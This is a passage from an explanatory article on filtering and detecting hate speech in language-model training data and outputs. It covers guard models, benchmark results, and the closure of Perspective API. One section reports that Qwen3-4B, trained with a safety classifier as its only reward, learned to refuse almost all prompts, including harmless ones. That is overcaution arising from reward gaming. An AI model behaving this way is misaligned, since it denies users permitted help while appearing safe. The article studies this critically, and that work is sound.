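Several of these strategies do not look for offensive language. A quality filter that compares pages with Wikipedia may remove friendly forum threads along with abusive ones, because neither kind reads like an encyclopedia. It could well keep a racist essay written in an academic style.

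Stranisci and Hardmeier found that the reports have become less informative over time. For example, the GPT-3 report explained how the training data was filtered, but the reports on GPT-4 and nine other models, including Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, did not. Google's report on Gemma mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content". That does not tell a reader which classifier Google used, where it set the threshold or what happened to a document with one flagged sentence.

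The survey measures only what developers disclose, and a developer may filter its data without reporting it. Rathi and Radford write that most leading AI companies use basic data filtering as part of their safety work, citing documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The survey also covers only English-language models, and its newest reports date from 2024.

### Open models in 2025 and 2026

Developers who publish their training data show more clearly how they filter it, and their methods differ. The Allen Institute for AI, which built Dolma, seems to have moved away from toxicity classifiers for web pages. For its next model, OLMo 2, the institute took web pages from another group's corpus, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026). That corpus contains the top 10% of pages as ranked by a quality classifier.

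*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a new web pipeline for the next model. It starts with 252.6 billion documents and removes 0.9% of them by matching page addresses against a blocklist aimed at spam and adult content. Filters for very short and very long documents remove 40%. Further steps deal with symbols, repetition, language and duplicates. The paper lists no toxicity classifier among the steps, although Soldaini and colleagues had planned to make Dolma's filters stricter.

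The pipeline does include a rule of the same form as IBM's, dropping a document if at least 20% of its sentences are "questionable". But this rule mainly concerns text quality, and one sign of a questionable sentence is a large number of capitalised words. The team also sorted the remaining pages into 24 topics, ranked them by quality within each topic, discarded the bottom 40% and repeated the best pages up to seven times. The quality classifier learned from examples of good text, from sources such as chatbot conversations and a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Abusive comments probably rank low, so the pipeline may remove some of them indirectly. But nothing in it measures hate speech, and a web address is little help in identifying a hateful page on an otherwise ordinary site.

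The *Apertus* team, by contrast, filtered for toxicity, but only in the nine languages mentioned earlier. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) reports that the team left text in languages with little data unchanged. Apertus's corpus covers 1,811 languages, so about 1,800 had no toxicity filter. This protects small languages from losing text to an unreliable classifier, but the model also learns from any abuse on their web pages.

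Some developers still use word lists. *From Data to Device* (July 2026) describes a German-first language model for mobile phones. Its developers used rules and word lists to remove profane text, and a public blacklist to exclude sites in categories such as adult content, malware and fake news. Together, all the filters reduced the data from 4.83 trillion words to 0.94 trillion, though much of that reduction came from steps unrelated to profanity.

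## Filtering what a model writes

A model can still write insults after its developer has filtered the training data, because no filter catches everything. The developer can also run a detector on the model's output to remove offensive sentences from a reply, choose among several possible continuations, or train the model to write text that the detector scores as less offensive.

### Removing flagged sentences

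IBM's AI platform, watsonx, splits each prompt and reply into sentences and scores each sentence separately. If the filter blocks a prompt, the user sees "The input was rejected as inappropriate". The filter replaces any flagged text in a reply with "Potentially harmful text removed". As with training data, removing a sentence can leave the rest without its context, but here the reader can see from the notice that something is missing.

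IBM enables the filter by default. Customers can set separate thresholds for prompts and replies, and a threshold of 1 turns the filter off. It works only for English, even though IBM has built a Spanish detector.

A developer does not have to remove everything that a detector flags. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the documentation for a free service that scores text and images, recommends treating the scores as signals rather than automatic decisions to block. It warns that a refusal that discusses harmful content can trigger a flag. For example, a filter might block the reply "I won't write a joke about immigrants being vermin," even though it is a good answer. The developer could send such replies to a human reviewer instead.

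### Choosing among continuations

A detector can also act before the reply is finished. Some language models use beam search, which builds several versions of a sentence in parallel and keeps the most likely ones. Tillmann and colleagues propose adding the non-HAP score (one minus the detector's score) to the model's score for each version, then choosing the version with the highest total.

This was demonstrated with BART, an older open model that can fill gaps in text. Given "Arabs always smell like" with a gap at the end, BART produced five candidates for the missing text.

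| Completion | BART's score | Non-HAP score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| sh*t | −1.080 | 0.161 | −0.919 |
| fire | −1.308 | 0.326 | −0.982 |
| garbage | −1.347 | 0.269 | −1.077 |
| roses | −1.407 | 0.860 | −0.546 |
| sh*t (with a full stop) | −1.572 | 0.149 | −1.423 |

BART alone would have ranked the first completion highest. Adding the detector changes the choice to "roses" because its non-HAP score is 0.699 higher, while its BART score is only 0.326 lower.

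Tillmann and colleagues call the new sentence "pleasant and acceptable". It is less offensive, but it still makes a claim about how all Arabs smell, so a sentence can have a low HAP score and still be prejudiced. All five candidates have this problem because the prompt already contains the generalisation, and re-ranking can only choose from the candidates the model produces.

The result also depends on the detector's weight. If the developer multiplied the non-HAP score by 0.4 before adding it, the insult would rank first again, with −1.016 against −1.062 for "roses". A larger weight makes the model more likely to choose an inoffensive sentence that fits the context badly. Tillmann and colleagues give only this one example, so it is unclear how often re-ranking improves a reply or makes it worse.

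Re-ranking can be slow because the detector has to score every candidate. A 100-token reply with five candidates at each step would need 500 scores. IBM's small detector takes 3.9 milliseconds per score on a graphics processor, so scoring the candidates one at a time would take about two seconds. Scoring several at once would be faster.

### Using the score as a reward

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so the detector does not have to run on every later reply. But the training reinforces anything that raises the reward, whether or not it makes the model less hateful. With the non-HAP score as the reward, "Arabs always smell like roses" would get a reward of 0.86 out of 1. A refusal such as "I can't help with that" would probably get an even higher one, whatever the user had asked.

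Alibaba's Qwen team (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a chat model with four billion parameters, using its guard model Qwen3Guard as the only source of reward. A response earned a reward of 1 if Qwen3Guard rated both the answer and any reasoning before it as safe, and 0 otherwise.

They also tried a hybrid reward, in which another model scored how helpful each answer was. An unsafe answer could earn at most −10 and a refusal at most −5, so the model usually did best by giving a safe and useful answer. The test set contained 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. The results below are for the mode without written reasoning.

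| Training | Safe, according to WildGuard | Safe, according to Qwen3-235B | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3Guard as the only reward | 100.0% | 99.7% | 96.6% |
| Hybrid reward | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% |

With Qwen3Guard as the only reward, the model became almost perfectly safe by refusing nearly everything. Refusing a harmful request is often right, but if the 96.6% refusal rate covers the whole test set, the model must also have refused at least about 135 of the 210 harmless prompts. The hybrid reward brought refusals below their original level while keeping most of the gain in safety.

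This is good evidence that a model can learn to pass a detector by giving unhelpful responses, but it concerns harmful requests in general. Qwen did not measure whether the model expressed fewer stereotypes. The hybrid reward would not prevent polite prejudice that Qwen3Guard rated safe and the other model rated helpful.

Qwen was right to use other models to judge the results, since a detector can't be used to find its own errors. But the two judges differed by almost 12 percentage points on the hybrid version. The stricter one, Qwen3-235B, was not fully independent, because Qwen had used a version of the same model to help label Qwen3Guard's training data. Hartmann and colleagues describe a similar problem with Perspective API, which developers used to label data, filter corpora and grade the resulting models. They argue that this reinforced the tool's errors instead of catching them.

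### What guard models look for

Guard models cover many harms that IBM's small detector does not, such as weapons, self-harm and privacy violations. They divide hate, abuse and profanity in different ways.

| Model | Hate speech | Harassment and insults | Profanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (Meta) | "Hate" | No category | No category |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | Part of "Unethical Acts" | Part of "Unethical Acts" | "Offensive language", part of "Unethical Acts" |
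| Granite Guardian (IBM) | Closest category is "social bias" | Insults count as "profanity" | "Profanity" |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | "Hate" | "Harassment" | No category |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | Depends on the policy | Depends on the policy | Depends on the policy |

A moderation model's category list determines what a developer can filter with it. For example, a company that wants a chatbot never to swear can't rely on Llama Guard or OpenAI's endpoint, because neither has a category for swearing like "I f*cking love my family". Llama Guard also has no obvious category for an insult like "You useless idiot". Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists 14 categories, and the closest is "Defamation", which normally means a false claim that damages someone's reputation.

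OpenAI's endpoint separates hate from harassment by the target. Hate must concern a characteristic such as race, religion, disability or caste, so OpenAI classes hateful content about chess players as harassment. Hate and harassment each have a further category for content that includes violence or serious harm, and every category has its own score. A developer could therefore set a lower threshold for threats than for ordinary rudeness. But OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and warns that policies based on the scores may need recalibration.

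IBM's own guard model uses separate labels for social bias and profanity instead of the single HAP label. *Granite Guardian* defines social bias as prejudice based on identity or characteristics, and profanity as "use of offensive language or insults". This groups insults with swearing and separates both from prejudice, much as Founta's team did with tweets. In one of its examples of social bias, an answer to a question about leadership describes one invented people, the Karethians, as resilient and another, the Dravaren, as nurturing and suited to supportive roles. The answer contains no rude words, so a detector that relied on offensive vocabulary would miss it.

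On watsonx, customers can use Granite Guardian only to check prompts, although the model can also judge replies. To check replies, they have to use the platform's HAP filter, which gives no separate score for prejudice.

Qwen3Guard is the least useful of these models for separating the three. Its "Unethical Acts" category includes hate speech, insults, threats and offensive language, along with defamation, extremism and misinformation about ethics. A developer therefore learns less about what is wrong with a reply from this label than from a HAP flag from IBM's detector.

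### A label for disputed cases

Unlike the others, Qwen3Guard can label a text "controversial" as well as "safe" or "unsafe". A controversial text is one whose safety depends on the context or on the application's rules. A developer can treat such texts as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode).

The Qwen team had few examples of controversial texts, so it trained pairs of models to find them, one with extra safe examples and the other with extra unsafe ones. The team then ran both models on texts that neither had trained on, and labeled a text controversial if the models disagreed. The label therefore marks texts whose classification depends on the mix of training examples. People may often disagree about the same texts, such as those containing reclaimed slurs, but the label doesn't measure human disagreement.

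The best mode depends on whose definition of harm the developer wants to follow. The table shows F1 for the largest version, which has eight billion parameters, on two collections of prompts.

| Test set | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis, which has stricter labels | 91.4% | 76.0% |
| OpenAI's moderation set, which has more permissive labels | 68.8% | 81.3% |

Qwen reports an average of 90.0% on seven English sets of prompts, but that average uses the better of two modes for each set. Either mode alone would average about 86%, slightly below the 87.0% of a rival model, PolyGuard. To reach 90.0%, a developer would need to know in advance which mode suited each kind of text. The two modes are still useful because an operator can make a children's service stricter than a forum for adults without training another model.

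### When the definition is a written policy

Granite Guardian can judge a text by a criterion that the developer writes, and other guard models accept a whole policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models, with roughly 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, that read a policy along with the text, reason about how the policy applies, and then give a verdict.

Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes a smaller model of this kind, released in August. The developer writes a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes violence against a protected group, and can add a definition of what counts. The probability of "yes" can be used as the score, as with Granite Guardian, so the model needs to produce only one token. To teach the model fine distinctions, Mistral had a language model rewrite safe texts so that they violated one policy but not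 a very similar one.

A written policy lets a developer resolve many of the hard cases directly. For example, the policy could say:

- An attack on people for their religion or ethnicity is a violation, even if it is polite.
- Quoting a slur in order to condemn it is not a violation.
- Swearing is a violation only if it insults someone.

Changing the third rule for a children's app would take a minute. People outside the company could also read the policy and object to it, which is much harder when the definition exists only in the labels of a million examples.

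But the model has to apply the policy correctly. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* with 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. They gave general-purpose models either short definitions of Bluesky's labels or a full policy that added longer explanations and detailed rules. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, 27 of which human annotators considered unsafe, the full policy roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. The best model, Gemini 3.5, reached an F1 of 0.60 with the full policy, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system.

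The study is only indirect evidence about hate speech, because Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators use for rudeness, intolerance and threats. Majumdar and colleagues instead took the detailed rules from the company that automates Bluesky's labels for content such as pornography, graphic images and self-harm. The F1 figures are also imprecise, because the random sample contained only 27 unsafe posts.

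Llama Guard did much worse than the general-purpose models. Its F1 on the random posts was 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the model it was built from, and it still scored lower when given the full policy. Meta lets developers rewrite the category descriptions in Llama Guard's prompt, but this result suggests that doing so may have little effect.

Two models can also apply the same policy differently. When Majumdar and colleagues gave Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 the full policy, Gemma labelled some posts "rude" that Qwen labelled safe. Gemma's justifications more often cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen's more often cited the exceptions. Each model cited only about half of the 177 rules, so a longer policy may have less influence than its author expects.

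OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which a model had to apply several policies to the same text and got credit only if it was right on all of them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model succeeded 46.3% of the time, compared with 32.5% for the model it was built from. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than a model reasoning from a policy. It also warns that the model's written reasoning can contain invented material and may not reflect the policy, so a plausible explanation doesn't prove that the model followed the policy.

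### Cost and delay

A model that reads a long policy for every reply needs much more computing than a small classifier that scores a sentence. In Majumdar and colleagues' tests, the open 31-billion-parameter Gemma model checked about 49 posts a minute with the full policy and 61 with only the short definitions. IBM's small detector can score about 6,400 sentences a minute on a four-core processor. The comparison is rough because the hardware differed and the posts included images.

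Filtering a busy chatbot's output gets expensive. Checking the 4,000 Bluesky posts with Gemini cost up to $49, depending on the length of the policy. At the highest price, a million posts would cost about $12,000. Shieldstral's cost falls somewhere between Gemini's and that of IBM's detector. It has three billion parameters and runs on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory.

Delay matters most when a chatbot displays its reply word by word. OpenAI's endpoint returns a score only once the reply is complete, so the developer must either hold the text back or show it before checking it. Qwen built a separate version of Qwen3Guard that classifies each token as it appears, which the team says reduces accuracy modestly. This version can stop a reply halfway through an insult, but it also has to classify unfinished sentences. In "'Foreigners ruin every town they move to' is a claim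 that the crime figures contradict", for example, the rebuttal comes only after the offensive part.

Developers can reduce the cost by using a small classifier first and sending only the texts it flags to a larger model. OpenAI does this for some subjects, such as self-harm, and in some cases shows the reply while the larger model is still checking it. Even so, OpenAI has used as much as 16% of its total computing power for this kind of safety reasoning in some launches. If a first classifier passed on 5% of a million posts, the $12,000 bill for Gemini would fall to about $600. But the larger model would never receive a polite stereotype that scored below the first classifier's threshold, so the first classifier needs high recall for hate speech, including hate speech without rude words.

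## How well the detectors work

A detector can do well on a test and still be wrong about most of the sentences it flags, because hate speech is rare. Suppose 5,000 of a million web sentences are hateful, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of the harmless sentences. It would flag 4,500 hateful sentences and 19,900 harmless ones.

| | Sentences | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 5,000 | 4,500 |
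| Harmless | 995,000 | 19,900 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 24,400 |

Only 18% of the flagged sentences are hateful. If p is the share of hateful sentences in the text, r the recall and f the share of harmless sentences that the detector flags, then:

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

On a test set in which half the sentences are hateful, the same detector would have 98% precision. To reach 50% precision on the web text with the same recall, it would have to flag only 0.45% of harmless sentences instead of 2%.

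Whether a precision of 18% is acceptable depends on what happens to the flagged text. A moderator reviewing it would read more than four harmless sentences for every hateful one. Deleting it from a training corpus would remove 2% of the harmless text, a small loss if the mistakes are spread evenly across all kinds of writing.

The rarity of toxic text also changes what a score means. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores on a balanced dataset, with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments. Suppose that 80% of the comments scoring 0.8 in such a dataset are toxic, or odds of 4 to 1. In text with one toxic sentence for every 199 harmless ones, the odds at that score fall to 4 to 199, so only 2% of the sentences scoring 0.8 are toxic. A sentence would need a score of 0.995 to be as likely toxic as harmless. These figures assume that web text differs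 from the balanced dataset only in the proportion of toxic sentences.

### Familiar and unfamiliar data

Most published results come from held-out data, which researchers set aside from the dataset they use for training, and detectors often score well on it. *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (2026) reports that RoBERTa correctly classified 91.0% of posts from Reddit and the social network Gab, and OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-20b 91.9%. But on another dataset, the two models classified only 74% and 76% correctly, and their macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, was 0.48.

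Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, can still be fairly high when a model detects hate poorly. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned one BERT model on the tweets from Davidson's team and another on those from Founta's team. Their macro F1 scores on held-out tweets were 0.71 and 0.70, respectively. About 95% of the tweets in each dataset were not hateful, and a model can easily classify most of those correctly. If F1 for the non-hateful tweets was 0.96, F1 for the hateful ones was only about 0.45.

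Held-out posts also share the training data's sources, search terms and annotators, so a detector can score well on them by learning patterns that don't hold elsewhere. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) ran small classifiers, Perspective and OpenAI's moderation endpoint on text from two other sources. F1 ranged from 0.72 to 0.84 on statements that language models had written about 34 groups, but only from 0.47 to 0.66 on posts by people. The first range overstates performance, because the researchers gave each detector the threshold that maximised its F1 on those same statements.

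The threshold made little difference to some classifiers, while others did much worse outside a narrow range. A developer therefore needs labelled sentences from their own text to choose a threshold. The good average score of IBM's detector on eight toxicity benchmarks is weak evidence of how it would perform on a web corpus.

### Targeted tests

To find out which sentences detectors get wrong, Röttger and colleagues interviewed 21 employees of organisations that monitor online hate or support its victims. They then wrote 3,728 short test cases, grouped into 29 tests that each cover one skill. Eighteen tests contain hateful sentences, and the other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble them. For example, "I love immigrants" differs by one word from "I hate immigrants". Five annotators checked each case, and the researchers discarded it if fewer than four agreed with the intended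 label.

The table shows how often the two BERT models and Perspective, as it was in December 2020, gave the right answer.

| Test | Example | BERT, Davidson data | BERT, Founta data | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless profanity | "I wish someone could get me the f*ck out of here" | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Implicit derogation | "[Group] belong in a zoo" | 71% | 61% | 85% |
| Reclaimed slurs | A speaker proudly uses a slur for themselves | 40% | 33% | 28% |
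| Counterspeech that quotes hate | "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful" | 27% | 33% | 16% |
| Negated hate | "No [group] deserves to die" | 13% | 12% | 4% |

All three detectors almost always classified harmless swearing correctly, partly because they were set up to detect only hate. The BERT models were trained on labels that separate hateful tweets from offensive ones, and the researchers used Perspective's "identity attack" score instead of its toxicity score. IBM's detector would probably fail this test because its category includes profanity.

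The detectors did much worse when the rest of a sentence reversed the meaning of a hateful phrase. Perspective flagged 96% of sentences that reject violence against a group. A training-data filter with this weakness would remove many replies to hate speech along with the hate speech.

The two BERT models classified 63% and 60% of all the cases correctly, and Perspective classified 77% correctly. A program that flagged every case would have scored 69%, because 69% of the cases were hateful.

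Failing one of these tests is more informative than passing it. The cases average about nine words and have clear answers, so a detector that passes may still struggle with long or ambiguous posts. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result shows only that a detector lacks a particular weakness. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the method to ten more languages, with 27 tests in each except Mandarin, which has 25. It omits reclaimed slurs because most of these languages have no direct equivalents.

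### One day on Twitter

To estimate how often a detector is right in ordinary use, researchers need a random sample of posts. Such samples are expensive to label because annotators have to read thousands of harmless posts to find a few hateful ones. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sampled 240,000 tweets from 21 September 2022, with 20,000 in each of eight languages and 20,000 from each of four countries where most tweets are in English. Three annotators labelled every tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. On average, 0.7% were hateful.

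Average precision, which is a detector's precision averaged over all levels of recall, was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on existing academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

Much of that drop occurs because hateful texts are rarer among the random tweets. A detector that assigned scores at random would have an average precision equal to the share of hateful texts, which is 69% in the English HateCheck and 0.7% in the random tweets. So 9.4% is far better than chance, and the drop does not mean that detectors are nine times worse at recognising hate on Twitter. The lower figure does, however, reflect the performance a user would get. Even the best detector for each language or country never had both precision and recall above 50% at the same threshold.

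Rarity was not the only problem:

- Offensive tweets that were not hateful made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample.
- Political hate was much more common on Twitter than in academic datasets, and the detectors often missed it. In German it made up 66% of all hate.

The second finding depends partly on how hate speech is defined. Tonneau and colleagues count "Greens are vermin" as hate speech, but many definitions exclude attacks on people for their political opinions, so a detector that doesn't flag the sentence may be correct under its own definition. The results for single countries are also imprecise. The sample from Kenya, for example, contained only 31 hateful tweets.

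Human moderators can make up for low precision if they have enough time. By reading the 1% of tweets with the highest scores, they would find 20% to 40% of the hate in most samples. To find more than 80%, they would have to read at least 10% of all tweets, or about 5.1 million a day in English. A training-data filter usually deletes flagged text without review, so on text like this it would have to delete at least 10% of the corpus to remove 80% of the hate.

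### Large models against small classifiers

Tonneau and colleagues found that language models did worse than specialised classifiers, but they tested only 8-billion-parameter models from 2024. In *Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?*, Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser (2025) tried many more prompts, including some with worked examples, and compared language models of similar size with encoders they had fine-tuned for each language. The table shows the best macro F1 for each type of model in five of the languages.

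| Language | Encoder, held-out posts | Language model, held-out posts | Encoder, HateCheck | Language model, HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| German | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| French | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| Arabic | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.67 |

The encoders matched or beat the language models on most posts from the dataset they had trained on, but they scored very poorly on HateCheck in French, Arabic and Hindi. A program that flagged nothing would score about 0.24 on the English version. The language models were much more consistent, although picking the best of many prompts for each language inflates their scores. Which type is better also depends on how much labelled data a developer has. An encoder overtook the language models after 100 to 200 training examples in Spanish, but needed 600 to 700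 in German.

Newer models do not always beat small classifiers. Becker and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to label the model-written statements and compared its labels with human ones. Its F1 was 0.865, against 0.864 for TweetHate, a small classifier, in the original study. GPT-5-mini found more of the hate, with a recall of 92% against 81%, but its precision was lower, at 82% against 89%.

Large models may detect rare hate speech better. Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.60 on random Bluesky posts, while the highest F1 in any of the Twitter samples was 0.47. The comparison is loose because the Bluesky test counted all unsafe posts, which were more common than hate speech was on Twitter.

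### Disagreement between systems

Two capable systems can give very different scores to the same sentence. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) generated more than 1.3 million sentences by combining 125 groups with hostile, neutral and friendly phrases. They scored the sentences with seven systems: two moderation endpoints, four general-purpose language models and Perspective.

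The average score for hostile sentences ranged from 0.51 with Perspective to 0.94 with Mistral's moderation endpoint. For sentences about "woke people", OpenAI's endpoint gave an average of 0.42 and Mistral's 0.94. These gaps overstate the disagreement somewhat, because the systems use different scales. OpenAI's endpoint seemed to flag sentences that scored above about 0.40, while Mistral's flagged those above 0.63.

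The systems disagreed about the friendly sentences in a way that rescaling their scores would not remove. Mistral's endpoint gave praise for members of the Ku Klux Klan a score above 0.99, and OpenAI's gave it 0.03. Mistral's score apparently depends on the group mentioned, and OpenAI's on what the sentence says about the group. For sentences of the form "All [slur] are great people" that used slurs against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores of at least 0.86, and OpenAI's endpoint gave 0.14 or less.

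Fasching and Lelkes did not have people label the sentences, so their study measures disagreement between systems rather than accuracy. Human labels might not settle whether the friendly sentences with slurs are hateful, since philosophers disagree about whether a slur is offensive in every context. The language models date from 2024 and the sentences are formulaic, but a developer who switches systems should still expect a different definition of hate as well as a different error rate.

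### Implicit hate

In *SoftHateBench*, Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) tested whether detectors recognise hostility that sounds like a reasonable argument. They had a language model rewrite 4,745 hateful posts, each as a general principle plus a claim about the group it targeted. For example, a passage might begin "Groups that increase crime harm the community" and assert that a certain group increases crime. A second version replaced the group's name with a coded term, and a third disguised the hostility as well. The table shows the share of passages that the detectors flagged. The last row shows the share of a sample of 500 that annotators accepted as implicit hate.

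| | Original post | Argument | Coded group | Disguised hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 detectors | 77% | 44% | 33% | 21% |
| Three small encoders | 57% | 17% | 11% | 7% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 71% | 17% | 5% | 1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92% | 70% | 49% | 50% |
| Accepted by annotators | – | 85% | 76% | 64% |

The annotators judged only about 64% of the most disguised passages to be hateful (last row), so GPT-5-mini's 50% should be compared with 64% rather than 100%. The small encoders and Llama Guard still missed nearly all of these passages. The test also contains no harmless passages, so a program that flagged everything would get a perfect score. A detector that catches more of these arguments might also flag more legitimate debate about crime or immigration.

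Su and colleagues argue that detectors miss disguised hate speech because they do not work out the unstated step in its argument. When the researchers added that step to the text, Qwen3-4B flagged 92% of the disguised passages, up from 23%. But the added step is often openly hostile, such as a claim that the targeted group harms the community, so the result may show only that explicit hate is easier to detect.

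Many researchers do not test properly for implicit hate. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a review of 56 studies from 2017 to 2025, only 30% of which fully addressed implicit hate.

### Languages other than English

On the random tweets, the average precision of the best detector for each language averaged 23.1% across the European languages and 9.3% across Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. English has the most labelled data, but its best detector reached only 10.1%, about the same as Arabic (10.2%) and Indonesian (11.1%), and far below French (37.7%).

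Tonneau and colleagues found no significant link between the amount of labelled data and detector performance. Detectors did better where academic datasets covered the groups that people actually attacked (a correlation of 0.76, from only 12 samples). More English data about other groups would therefore not help much.

A detector built for one country can beat a general one. On Nigerian tweets, a classifier developed for Nigeria had an average precision of 30.9%, against 8.6% for Perspective. Part of that lead may be because the annotators' guidelines drew on the definition used to train the Nigerian classifier.

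Large language models still detect hate speech less well in languages with little data. *Large Language Models as Detectors or Instigators of Hate Speech* (Ibrahim, Mulford and Batista-Navarro, 2025) tested five families of models on English and three Ethiopian languages, Afaan Oromo, Amharic and Tigrigna. The models did well in English and much worse in the other three. Detectors can also perform poorly in languages they nominally support. Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97, according to earlier research that Hartmann and colleagues cite.

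### The rise and closure of Perspective API

Perspective became the standard tool for measuring toxicity after its launch in 2017. It was free, covered 18 languages and at its peak handled 500 million requests a day. The service will end on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool. Jigsaw will not help users move to another service.

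Hartmann and colleagues sorted the 241 papers in their review by purpose.

| Purpose | Papers |
|---|---|
| Testing Perspective as a detector | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Studying online discussion | 50 |
| Filtering pretraining data | 29 |
| Criticising the tool or its use | 18 |

In 140 of these papers, the researchers relied on Perspective's scores to reach a finding or select data. But the scores were not calibrated to how common or severe toxicity was, or to how many people would object, even though the documentation explains a score of 0.8 as meaning that 8 out of 10 people would. Researchers who turned the scores into yes-or-no labels often did not report the cut-off they used.

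Jigsaw also retrained the model without numbering the versions or publishing a list of changes. In a 2023 study, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts in *RealToxicityPrompts* with a later version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which reduced the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of the 37 language models in HELM, a widely used benchmark.

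A language model tested after the update could therefore look safer than an older one even if the two behaved the same. Retraining was reasonable because slurs and coded terms change, but replacing the old version instead of keeping it available under its own version number caused harm. After the closure, nobody will be able to rerun either version.

### When one tool labels, filters and grades

Using Perspective to filter training data, filter outputs and grade the model could hide its errors. Suppose it scores counterspeech as abusive but gives politely worded prejudice a low score. Filtering the training data then removes the counterspeech and keeps the prejudice, so the model writes less counterspeech and repeats some of the prejudice. If the developer also grades the model with Perspective, it gets a good score for both behaviors. Only human graders or an unrelated detector could reveal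 the errors.

Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for this loop is qualitative, so its effect on real models is uncertain. Becker and colleagues found a possible example with newer tools. OpenAI's moderation endpoint scored highest on every measure on text labeled by OpenAI's own GPT-5-mini, but slightly below TweetHate on text labeled by humans. The researchers suspect that the endpoint led because OpenAI developed both models, although the two sets of text also differed. Replacing Perspective with another company's models would not by itself break the loop.

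Perspective was still often the best tool available. On the random tweets, it beat the best open classifier in seven of the eight languages, all but German. The lead was large in French (37.7% against 16.0%) and small in English (10.1% against 9.0%). Tonneau and colleagues attribute this to Jigsaw's focus on real-world use and unfamiliar text, which academic developers tend to neglect. The paper by Hartmann and colleagues, which Manuel Tonneau co-wrote, accepts the result.

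The paper also points out that Jigsaw published tests of its own tool's biases, so Perspective's faults are better documented than those of its commercial rivals. This is a good reason for choosing Perspective as a detector, but it does not justify grading a model with Perspective when the model was trained with Perspective's scores.

### Requirements for a successor

Hartmann and colleagues propose ten requirements for a replacement, five technical and five concerning its governance.

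| Requirement | What it means |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Every result names a fixed version of the tool |
| Validity | The developers state what the tool measures and where it stops being reliable |
| Context | The tool accepts the speaker, the target and earlier messages |
| Uncertainty | The score reflects how far people agree |
| Languages | The developers report performance for each language separately |
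| Independence | The tool is open source and separate from the models it evaluates |
| Transparency | Outsiders can inspect the model, training data and annotation rules |
| Legitimacy | Affected communities help define toxicity, and their disagreements stay on record |
| Accountability | Independent auditors publish their findings, and the maintainers publish their fixes |
| Sustainability | Several institutions provide the money |

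Some of these requirements are easy to meet. Training on the share of annotators who object, as Wulczyn's team did with Wikipedia comments, already moves scores towards human agreement. Fixed versions mainly require record-keeping. Long-term funding is harder, and Hartmann and colleagues don't estimate the cost or test a tool built to their requirements.

They conclude that no existing classifier meets both of the first two requirements. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data and so inherits that data's definition of toxicity. They also criticise OpenAI's endpoint because the model behind its name can change. That criticism is too sweeping, since Becker and colleagues used a dated version from September 2024. But OpenAI still controls how long that version remains available, and Perspective's users are now dealing with the same kind of dependence.

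Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets to preserve part of the record. Researchers can compare new detectors with those scores, but they cannot use them to learn how Perspective would have scored a new sentence.

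## Whose language is flagged by mistake

Detectors make more mistakes on some people's text than on others'. Researchers call a classifier biased if its error rates differ between groups. They usually compare false positive rates, the share of each group's harmless texts that the classifier flags. A classifier that flags 2% of harmless sentences about straight people and 20% of harmless sentences about gay people is biased against text about gay people. A classifier can also be biased against text *by* a group, such as posts in a dialect that few outsiders use.

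A higher flag rate does not prove bias. In Civil Comments, for example, Borkan and colleagues report that raters judged 28% of the comments that mentioned gay people to be toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. A perfect classifier would therefore flag comments that mention gay people more than three times as often as comments overall. To show bias, researchers need to know which of the flagged texts were harmless. Studies of single classifiers usually have labels for this, but most studies of web corpora do not.

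### Identity words

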